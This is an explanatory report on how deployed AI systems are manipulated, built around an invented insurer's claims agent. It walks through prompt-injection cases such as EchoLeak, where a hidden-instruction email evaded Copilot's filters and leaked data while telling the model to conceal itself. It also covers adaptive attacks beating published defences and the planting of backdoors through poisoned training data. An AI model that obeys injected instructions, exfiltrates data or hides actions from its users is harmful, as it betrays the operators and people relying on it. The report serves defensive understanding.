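# Manipulating deployed AI systems, and how shared open-source components add to the risk

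## What an enterprise AI system is made of and where it can be manipulated

Manipulating an AI system means changing what it does without authorization. An attacker can work through the text the system receives, the data it was trained on, its internal parameters, its settings or the software around it. Some of these attacks, such as tampering with programs or stealing passwords, fall under ordinary computer security. The rest belong to adversarial machine learning, a younger field that studies attacks on how AI models learn from data and respond to it.

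Companies usually assemble these systems from open-source software, which anyone may use, inspect and change, and increasingly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour. An attacker who wants to change what a company's AI does can therefore target the company or one of its suppliers. An attack that reaches its victims through a component from a supplier is called a supply-chain attack.

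### An insurer's claims assistant

Take an invented insurer that has built an assistant for household claims. The assistant has these parts:

- an open-weight language model, which the insurer's engineers downloaded from a model hub, a public site for models and datasets such as Hugging Face;
- an inference server, the program that loads the model and answers requests with it;
- a gateway, which stands between the insurer's applications and several model providers, routes each request to one of them and holds the access keys;
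- an orchestration framework, the code that fixes the order of work: find documents, assemble the text for the model, call the model, act on the answer;
- a document store, which the assistant searches afresh for every claim;
- two MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to an AI system through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (one reads and updates the claims database, the other sends email);
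- several hundred packages, which are bundles of ready-made code.

Because the assistant can take actions through software tools as well as produce text, it counts as an agent.

A policyholder reports a burst pipe on the insurer's website and attaches a plumber's invoice. The insurer has to process both the report and the invoice, though it wrote neither and has no reason to trust their contents. A software package converts the invoice from PDF to plain text. Nobody at the insurer has met the people who wrote the package, but the insurer trusts that their code only extracts text.

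The framework then searches the document store for passages about burst pipes and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The store holds policy wording written by the insurer's lawyers and a handling manual written by its claims staff, but also old letters from claimants, builders and solicitors.

Next, the framework joins the system prompt (the standing instructions from the insurer's developers), the retrieved passages, the claim and the invoice into one text. Data and instructions therefore reach the model through the same channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this shared channel (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It compares the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old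 attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. In prompt injection, the equivalent attack on a language model, an attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its operator.

The assembled text goes to the gateway, which sends routine claims to the open-weight model on the insurer's own machines and difficult ones to a commercial model over the internet. The gateway therefore handles every prompt and holds the keys to every account. It comes from an open-source project, and the insurer's engineers wrote its routing rules.

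Another open-source project wrote the inference server. The model's authorship is harder to trace, because a laboratory trained it on text by millions of people who did not know they were contributing. Someone else may then have fine-tuned it (trained it further on narrower data) or compressed it, and uploaded the result under a new name. Hugging Face has counted more than 151,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, with some 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Hugging Face (2026) also found that independent developers accounted for 17% of all downloads from its hub before 2022 and 39% in 2025. The insurer cannot check what a model will do by reading its billions of parameters, so it trusts whoever uploaded them.

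The model first outputs a request to look up the policy. The framework passes this to the database server, written by the insurer's own developers, which returns the policy record as more text for the model to read. On the next pass, the model produces a payment of £640 and a draft email. The insurer has given control of its outgoing mail to an email server written by an outside developer. A claims handler must approve large payments, but small ones go through without review. Vassilev and colleagues describe how this loop exposes agents to hijacking, because each result becomes part of the model's context and hostile text there can redirect later actions.

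*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might abuse such a system by the access they have. The policyholder is an end user with legitimate access. Employees and contractors who prepare training data are insiders. Model hub operators and package authors are supply-chain intermediaries, who control files before they reach the insurer. External adversaries have no legitimate access and must work indirectly, for example through web pages that a laboratory later collects as training data. The scheme is a synthesis of earlier literature and does not measure how often each group attacks. It explains why checks on suppliers do not protect against a dishonest policyholder, who uses the system after those checks are finished.

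### Packages and the people who publish them

A package is reusable code that does a common job, such as reading a PDF or sending a web request. To install one, a developer types a short command with its name, and an installer program downloads it from a registry, a public store of packages such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an account can publish there, and no person has to read the code before it appears.

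Most packages depend on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, and the installer installs them all. Suppose the insurer's developers install the orchestration framework. The framework needs a package that communicates with web services, which needs one that manages network connections, which may need still others. Packages brought in by another dependency, rather than chosen by the developers, are called transitive dependencies, and the developers may never learn their names.

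A package normally runs with the same rights as the program that loads it. A package that reads invoices for an assistant can therefore also read any file or key the assistant can access, and send the contents elsewhere, if its developers wrote it to do so.

A package's maintainers are the people with the right to publish new versions of it. A package may be backed by a company or maintained by one person in their spare time. Many projects publish through a release pipeline, an automated system that tests, builds and uploads each new version. The pipeline needs permission to publish, often through a stored credential. Anyone who steals that credential or changes the pipeline's steps can publish under the package's real name. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, twice in 2026.

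Developers often specify a range of acceptable versions for a dependency, so an installation on Tuesday can bring in code that did not exist on Monday. They can prevent this by pinning the dependency to an exact version, ideally with a checksum (a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do). Batzolis and colleagues treat updates as a separate stage for the same reason, since new versions spread automatically through a channel the company already trusts, often without review. They add that many models in circulation have no means of verifying their integrity because signing standards are not widely adopted.

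### How much of it is open source

Nearly all company software contains some open-source components. Black Duck's *2026 OSSRA Report* (2026) covers audits of 947 commercial codebases from November 2024 to October 2025, and 98% of them contained open-source components. The average application had 1,180 such components, up from 911 in the previous edition. In a typical codebase, 64% of the components were transitive. Multiplying the two averages suggests about 755 transitive components per application.

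Black Duck sells these audits and gains from alarming numbers. Its customers commissioned them for mergers, regulatory compliance and internal risk reviews, and 415 of the 947 codebases came from enterprise software and online services, so an insurer's own systems might differ. The 98% figure could be corrected considerably and still support the same conclusion, but the average of 1,180 is less reliable. Another recurring survey, Open Source Initiative's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026), can't be used to check either figure because its 700-odd respondents were all already open-source users.

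Figures for AI models are less settled. In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Much of this use was experimental, and only 51% of those using open models ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. That means about 40% of all the developers surveyed ran an open model in production and about 45% ran a closed one. Black Duck, in research separate from its audits, reports that 49% of organisations ship open-source AI models in their software.

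Gateway operators can count actual traffic, in tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter use:

- On Databricks' gateway the open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November, as Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reported. The data come from more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026).
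- On Vercel's it went from about 11% in April to 62% on 22 August, though Constellation Research warns against treating one gateway as the market. In June only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise gateway customers had an open-weight model in production.
- On OpenRouter it was 72% in September but only 27% of spending, a figure from the consultancy Capgemini that Marchandon, in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*, reported for Reuters.

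All three companies serve customers who want to switch between models, which probably raises the share. Token counts also give more weight to cheap models used for bulk work.

A survey not based on gateway traffic found a lower open-source share. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 400 American decision-makers in September for Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on enterprise AI. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports the share as 19%, up from 11%, but does not make clear whether this is a share of spending. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models, so its interest is opposite to Mozilla's.

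Open-weight models now appear to do a substantial and fast-growing share of companies' AI work, though nobody seems to have measured that share well. The uncertainty matters less for the rest of the assistant. If the insurer replaced its downloaded model with a closed one, it would still run the open-source gateway, framework and packages. Constellation Research observes that many firms also rent open-weight models from a hosting provider. These firms depend on the provider to run the inference server well.

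### What attackers want and what they can reach

The NIST taxonomy (NIST AI 100-2 E2025) gives a common vocabulary for attacks on these systems. For generative AI, which includes language models, Vassilev and colleagues list four attacker aims. An integrity violation makes the system serve the attacker's purpose instead of its owner's. A privacy compromise obtains restricted information, such as another claimant's medical letter. An availability breakdown keeps other people from using the service. Misuse enablement bypasses the owner's limits, as when someone talks the claims assistant into writing a convincing fraudulent invoice.

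Changed outputs and unauthorised actions both fall under integrity. The insurer would want to distinguish them, since a handler can correct a wrong assessment but may never recover a payment. Stolen access keys fit the scheme less well because Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit how models learn from data, and leave conventional attacks on the surrounding platform to older security taxonomies.

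Their list of what an attacker may control has the same limit. For generative AI, it consists of queries to the model, outside resources the model will read, training data, and the model's parameters. Control of source code appears only in the part on predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), with a remark that third-party libraries are often open source. The list has no category for configuration. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, cover more of the insurer's position. Their attackers include one who tampers with packages, plug-ins or model files, and an insider with access to deployment settings.

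Together, these give an attacker five points of access: inputs (both queries and documents), training data, weights, configuration and code. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data or by altering the weights directly.

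An attacker can use the same point of access for different aims. One hostile letter in the document store could get a false claim approved or make the assistant email out somebody else's file. The damage depends on what the assistant has permission to do. Natanzi and Tang note that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. An attacker who learns which open-weight model the insurer runs can also download a copy and test attacks on it. This comes close to what Vassilev and colleagues call a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system.

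| Part of the assistant | Who wrote it | Point of access | Manipulation it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and attachments | Claimants, repairers | Inputs | Prompt injection |
| Document store | Insurer's staff, outside correspondents | Inputs | Planted passages that surface in later claims |
| Open-weight model | A laboratory, often then an independent developer | Training data, weights, code | Data poisoning, backdoors, model files that run code |
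| Inference server | Open-source project | Code, configuration | Taking over or crashing the server through a flaw |
| Gateway | Open-source project; insurer's routing rules | Code, configuration | Stealing keys, reading prompts, diverting requests to another model |
| Framework and system prompt | Open-source project; insurer's developers | Code, configuration | Changing instructions, skipping approval steps |
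| MCP servers | Insurer's developers; an outside developer | Code, inputs | False tool results, unauthorised payments or emails |
| Packages | Hundreds of separate maintainers | Code | Malicious releases that run with the assistant's own rights |

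## Manipulation through the instructions and documents a system reads

A language model's behaviour depends on the text it receives, so an attacker who controls some of that text may be able to manipulate the model without access to its weights or code. The most direct method is to edit the system prompt, the operator's instructions that come before every conversation. Changing one sentence in it can alter every answer the system gives.

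### The edit to Grok's system prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt there. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence, in reply to unrelated questions. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, described an "unauthorized modification" that instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees changing them without review, and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

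The company did not name the person, publish the altered wording or explain how the change got past review. One of Grok's replies to a user attributed the change to a rogue employee, but a chatbot cannot find out who edited its prompt, so the reply isn't evidence. The company's promise of new checks on employees does suggest that an insider made the change. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, about three months earlier, according to The Decoder (2025).

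Someone could do the same to the insurer's claims assistant, for example by adding an instruction to treat one repairer's invoices as already checked. X users noticed Grok's odd replies within hours because thousands of people were reading them in public. An insurer's claim decisions aren't public, so a careful edit could go unnoticed for much longer.

Against insiders with access to deployment settings, Natanzi and Tang recommend defences familiar from other kinds of computer security, namely audit logs, approval workflows and separation of duties (so that nobody can both write and approve a change). These controls can work because the company knows who is supposed to write the system prompt. Much of the other text that the assistant reads, such as a plumber's invoice, comes from strangers, and the insurer can't require approval for what they write.

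### Why a model has no dependable boundary between instructions and data

The usual comparison is with SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form text separately so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

Language models have no equivalent, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* in December 2025. A model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can label the untrusted parts and train the model to give them less weight, but the labels are tokens too, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey instructions in those parts. SQL injection and prompt injection therefore have a similar cause, but the same fix doesn't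 work for both. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find a complete fix for prompt injection.

His example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it. The insurer's version is an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, which the claims handler can't see but the PDF package extracts. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker writes something the AI system later reads, without ever using the system. The text could also be on a web page or in the description of a software tool. In one case, an injection read by a coding agent led to a malicious software release.

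David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He compares the model to a confused deputy, an older security term for a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the harm they can do. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

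He also fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, which peaked around 2010. This forecast rests on an analogy, and the best-documented attack on a large company's assistant so far came from researchers.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but the email it searches can come from anyone. In January 2025 researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot send company data to an outsider. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack in detail.

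The email had no attachment or malware. The researchers had divided its long text into sections, each presented as a guide to a routine matter such as staff onboarding or leave of absence. The same instructions followed each heading. Search systems of this kind commonly cut long documents into chunks and convert each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They convert the user's question in the same way and return the chunks with the closest numbers. An email about one subject would match few questions, so the researchers covered many subjects in one email.

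The instructions in the email were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's prompt injection classifier did not block the email.

Nothing happened until an employee asked Copilot about one of those subjects. Copilot then retrieved part of the hostile email along with genuine company material, and put both into the model's input. The email instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input, which could include earlier chat messages and any document Copilot had fetched for the employee. It also instructed the model never to mention the email, so the employee would have no reason to suspect it.

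Copilot couldn't send email, so the researchers had it write a web address that pointed to their own server and included the stolen text. Opening the address would send the text to the server's logs. Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them. The researchers then presented the address as an image, because browsers load images without a click. Microsoft had restricted images to a list of approved sites, but one of them was a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, and the researchers sent the data through it.

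Each of Microsoft's safeguards was sensible, and Aim's researchers needed about three months to get past all of them, their chief technology officer told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. It finished the repair on its own servers before Aim published on 11 June, and customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that the changes included stripping images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. They also report new options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts.

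Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected, and Aim knew of no victims either. Nobody outside Microsoft seems to have checked this, but no evidence has contradicted it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. These scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how much harm was done.

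Aim sells protection against this kind of attack. Its accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore outside email. That setting may have been added with the fix.

Researchers have since found similar flaws elsewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, in which an email with invisible instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it out. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no known victims. Microsoft has also disclosed and fixed a later Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824,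 which let an outsider obtain information through injected commands.

### Planting false information in the document store

The EchoLeak email could sit in a mailbox for weeks until somebody asked a question that triggered it. An attacker can also plant false information that takes effect after a similar delay. In this variant, called poisoning the document store, the text need not contain any instructions.

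Suppose a dishonest builder sends the insurer a letter with a paragraph that looks like an extract from the claims manual, stating that burst-pipe repairs under £5,000 need no inspection. A clerk files the letter. Months later, the assistant searches for passages about burst pipes, finds the paragraph alongside the real manual and relies on it. For this to work, the search must rank the paragraph highly, and the model must favour it over any genuine passage that contradicts it. Repeating the words of a likely question helps the paragraph rank highly, and planting several letters that agree may help persuade the model.

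A detector trained to find hidden commands could miss that paragraph, because it contains a false statement of fact and no command. The insurer would do better to record where each document came from. Natanzi and Tang recommend labels showing a document's source and lists of approved sources. With these, the assistant could take rules only from documents by the lawyers and claims staff, and use outside letters only as evidence about the current claim. This takes some staff time and fails if the attacker can edit the manual. The insurer would also still have to check whether a claimant's letter is true, as insurers did long before AI.

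### Why defences do well on fixed tests

Developers have tried many ways of making models ignore injected instructions, and most looked successful when first published. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules.

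Most of the original tests had used a fixed set of attacks, often copied from earlier papers and written before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence and try again. Nasr and colleagues built attackers that repeatedly propose a batch of texts, measure how close each comes to success, and use the best to write the next batch. One version used a language model to rewrite promising texts. Another trained the attacking model by rewarding it for successes. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

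Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks parts of the input with special symbols so that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against them, but the adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time against both. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One effective trick was to present the hostile action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could fulfil the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't prevent this, because the model already treats the hostile action as part of carrying it out.

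The team also tested RPO, a defence that uses an automatically optimised prompt to protect against jailbreaks, and the attacks succeeded 96% to 98% of the time. Other defences, such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

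These figures are a poor guide to how often a criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how difficult each defence was to break. They tested each defence alone, while a company might use several together, and they warn against comparing the rates with one another because the tests differed. They did show that a low rate on a fixed test is very little evidence of how a defence will hold up against an attacker who can practise.

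A later test found a smaller gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive attacks.

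### Success rates in late 2026

Models have improved a good deal since then. Fixed attacks rarely work on the leading models, and attacks that people wrote in the Gray Swan Arena, a public competition, now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, report these figures in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* and ask whether the problem is solved.

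The researchers built a stronger attacker from teams of AI agents that write injections, see how the target model responds, and share notes and their best attempts. They tried it on 100 invented scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and the injected text tries to make it also record someone's vital signs in a health tracker. They deliberately chose harmless goals like this one. A model might refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, even if it has been fooled about who is giving the orders. With a harmless goal, the test measures only whether the model follows instructions from the wrong source.

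The researchers tested four versions of Gemini and several open-weight models, and every one resisted injected instructions less well when a more capable model ran the attack. Even the most robust models followed them when they faced the strongest versions of the attacker. Published test results may therefore go out of date as attackers improve, even if the defending model never changes. The researchers had switched off Google's filters outside the model, so Google's complete products should do better.

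*BrowseSafe++* (2026) covered Claude and GPT models too. It tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks each and gave the attacker up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections worked on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. Adapted injections worked on 31% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% for the other five.

The first number alone would predict such results if every attempt had the same probability *p* of success and the attempts were independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would then be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, that comes to 47% after 64 attempts and 63% after 100. The table compares this formula with the results from *BrowseSafe++*. Its last column covers only attacks that tried to make the agent change something, such as a setting or a record, rather than just give a false answer.

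| Model | Original injection | Formula, 64 attempts | Measured, up to 64 adapted attempts | Measured, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% | 83.51% |

Sonnet 5 did much better than the formula predicted, presumably because on many tasks it resisted every version the attacker tried. GPT-5.5 did much worse than predicted because its attacker learned from each failure. GPT-5.5 also had the lowest rate of the four on the original injections, so a buyer comparing only those rates would have ranked it above Sonnet 5.

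Both of the stronger models were much harder to manipulate into changing something than into giving a wrong answer, which suggests that the insurer's payments are safer than its claim assessments. But even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker with many possible victims. If an email with injected instructions works on 1% of the assistants that read it, it should succeed about 100 times when 10,000 assistants read it.

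Some evidence suggests that better training makes attacks more expensive. *SecPO* (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B against adaptive attacks and cut their success rate about tenfold. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. That average excludes spending on failed attempts, so an attacker would pay more, but it is still small compared with the £640 that the insurer's assistant can pay out without review. In 75 of 140 successful attacks in one set of tests, the trained model also finished the user's original task, which would make the attack harder to notice. Many of the injections that still worked presented the hostile action as a necessary step, the same trick that had beaten Prompt Sandwiching.

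### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

If some injections will always succeed, a company can still design the system to limit what they achieve. In the blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three, and so does the insurer's assistant, which can search the claims database, read strangers' letters and send email.

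Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The insurer could have ordinary software restrict outgoing mail to the address on the policy record, regardless of the model's output. David C passes on a stricter rule, which Willison helped to formulate: while a model is reading someone's text, it should have no more rights than that person. A claimant can't approve a payment, so an assistant that has read a claimant's letter couldn't approve one either. The rule is easy to understand and would prevent many attacks, but it would also stop the assistant from reading letters and then paying small claims, which is largely why the insurer built it.

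CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to keep more of the system's usefulness. It divides the work between two models. One receives only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted documents and can return values, such as an amount or a date, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks it against rules before every action.

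For a burst pipe, the plan might be to extract the total from the invoice, look up the policy, and pay the policyholder's registered account if the total is within the limit. A hidden sentence in the invoice can't add a step to this plan, because the model that wrote the plan was never given the invoice. The sentence could still make the second model report the wrong total. The design also works less well when the right next step depends on what a document says, as it often does with a solicitor's letter.

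*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) measured this trade-off. Its new attack cases succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the system with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit a set of 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single attack. The difference in security between the two defences might therefore be chance, though the difference in completed tasks is too large to be.

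Most companies would choose PromptArmor based on those numbers. But the new cases came from a taxonomy of attacks, and an attacker who adapted to PromptArmor might do better, as attackers did against many of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested. CaMeL's main protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the injection should help an attacker less.

A less drastic option, used by Progent, is to leave the model's planning alone and have separate software check each action against a policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against Progent and an adaptive attack 2.6%. With no defence, the rate was 58% in a simulated Slack workspace and 19% in a simulated bank. The adaptive attack was a single template written by hand, much weaker than the automated searches in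 the other studies, and the paper calls the result suggestive.

### What open source adds

Copilot and Grok were proprietary products, but keeping their code and current model weights private did not prevent either incident. Whoever changed Grok's prompt needed access to xAI's settings, and Aim's researchers worked out how Copilot behaved by experimenting with it.

Secrecy kept Ravia's team from fully using one of its ideas, which was to make the email match more questions by altering its spelling in ways that changed the embedding but left the text readable to the model. In a trial on one of OpenAI's embedding models, the alterations changed the embedding a lot. The team couldn't tune the email to Copilot, though, because Microsoft had not published details of its search engine. Their simpler method with the many headings worked well enough. Against an assistant with an openly available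 search component, the attacker could have prepared the better version on their own computer.

Downloaded weights allow something similar for the language model. An attacker who has them can calculate how each change to a text would affect the output, instead of guessing. So far, this has been a modest advantage. Nasr and colleagues call such methods unreliable for language models and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly, which need only the model's answers. Kurakin and colleagues cite newer work showing that the calculated attacks are less effective on large recent models. Their own attacker learns from the target's responses, so it works on closed models too.

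It is less clear whether an attack developed on an open-weight model also works on a closed one. In a review of earlier research, Kurakin and colleagues write that attacks produced by models trained to attack seem to transfer fairly well between models. The human-written attacks from the Gray Swan Arena transfer to the newest closed models at a rate of under 1%, perhaps because developers have trained their models on similar attacks. BrowseSafe++ found that 28% of its tasks could be attacked successfully on all seven agents. This suggests that the models share a weakness, but the attacker had developed a separate injection for each one, so the result doesn't show that a single text would have worked on all of them. On this evidence, an open-weight model is useful for finding ideas, but an attacker would probably have to revise them against the real target.

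The clearer advantage for the attacker is privacy. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, and that a company watching for failed tool calls might catch them. An attacker who rehearses on a downloaded copy of the insurer's model and framework makes those failed calls privately, so the first attempt the insurer sees could already work.

Companies that choose open-weight models may get weaker resistance to injection. Kurakin and colleagues found "remarkably low" resistance in Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, three capable open-weight models. Their developers may have done less training against injection, since publishing the weights doesn't by itself make a model more likely to follow an attacker's instructions. Open weights also let a company train the model further to improve its resistance, which it can't do with a closed model without the owner's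 cooperation. The tenfold improvement in SecPO came from further training of an open-weight model.

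## Poisoned training data and altered model weights

An injected instruction works only while it is in the model's input. An attacker who changes the weights, by poisoning the training data or altering a finished model, can affect every system that runs the model for as long as companies keep using it. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears, because companies would soon replace a model that always misbehaved.

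### How training creates a backdoor

A language model learns by predicting text. Training software compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over billions of tokens, most of which nobody at the laboratory has read.

Suppose someone wants the insurer's assistant to approve false claims. They choose a trigger that honest claims never contain, such as the name of an invented repair firm. They then write training examples in pairs. Both examples in a pair contain the same claim, but one includes the firm's name and shows the assistant approving the claim, while the other omits the name and shows a normal assessment. The name is the only difference between the two claims, so training makes approval depend on it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing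 Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, used 2,345 such pairs to plant a backdoor in coding agents. The trigger was a short comment in a line of code, and it made the agents upload a file of credentials to the attacker's server.

Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared poisoned and clean versions of a model on standard benchmarks, where they averaged 58.5% and 58.3% respectively. Guessing the trigger without some clue is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

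A clumsy backdoor can still show up in tests. The largest model that Zhan and colleagues used, with 30 billion parameters, solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks before they inserted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. Anyone who compared the two versions would have noticed the drop.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two of the ways a backdoored model's internal activity changes when the trigger appears. Attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token, focuses on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes much more predictable, because a request for a poem about joy normally has many possible responses, but the trigger makes the model give the attacker's fixed reply.

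Researchers at Inria in Paris studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), they report separate internal features for detecting the trigger, passing on the signal and tracking the new language. Turning off some of the features that passed on the signal could suppress the switch. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the model's later behaviour, so finding them may not be enough to disable the backdoor.

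### The 250-document experiment

Laboratories collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. This was reassuring because larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to write more to poison them.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's text. They also trained the two smallest models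 on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from a genuine document. The trigger, a short made-up tag, came next, followed by 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents should produce gibberish whenever it encounters the tag. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less probable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

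The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The number of documents needed was only roughly constant across sizes, since 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 520 in the others, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended with similar results.

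The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training text depends on the size of the model:

| Model | Training text (20 tokens per parameter) | Share taken up by 420,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the attack still worked. If success had depended on this share, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the smallest model's share, and about 155,000 to reach the 0.1% used in earlier research.

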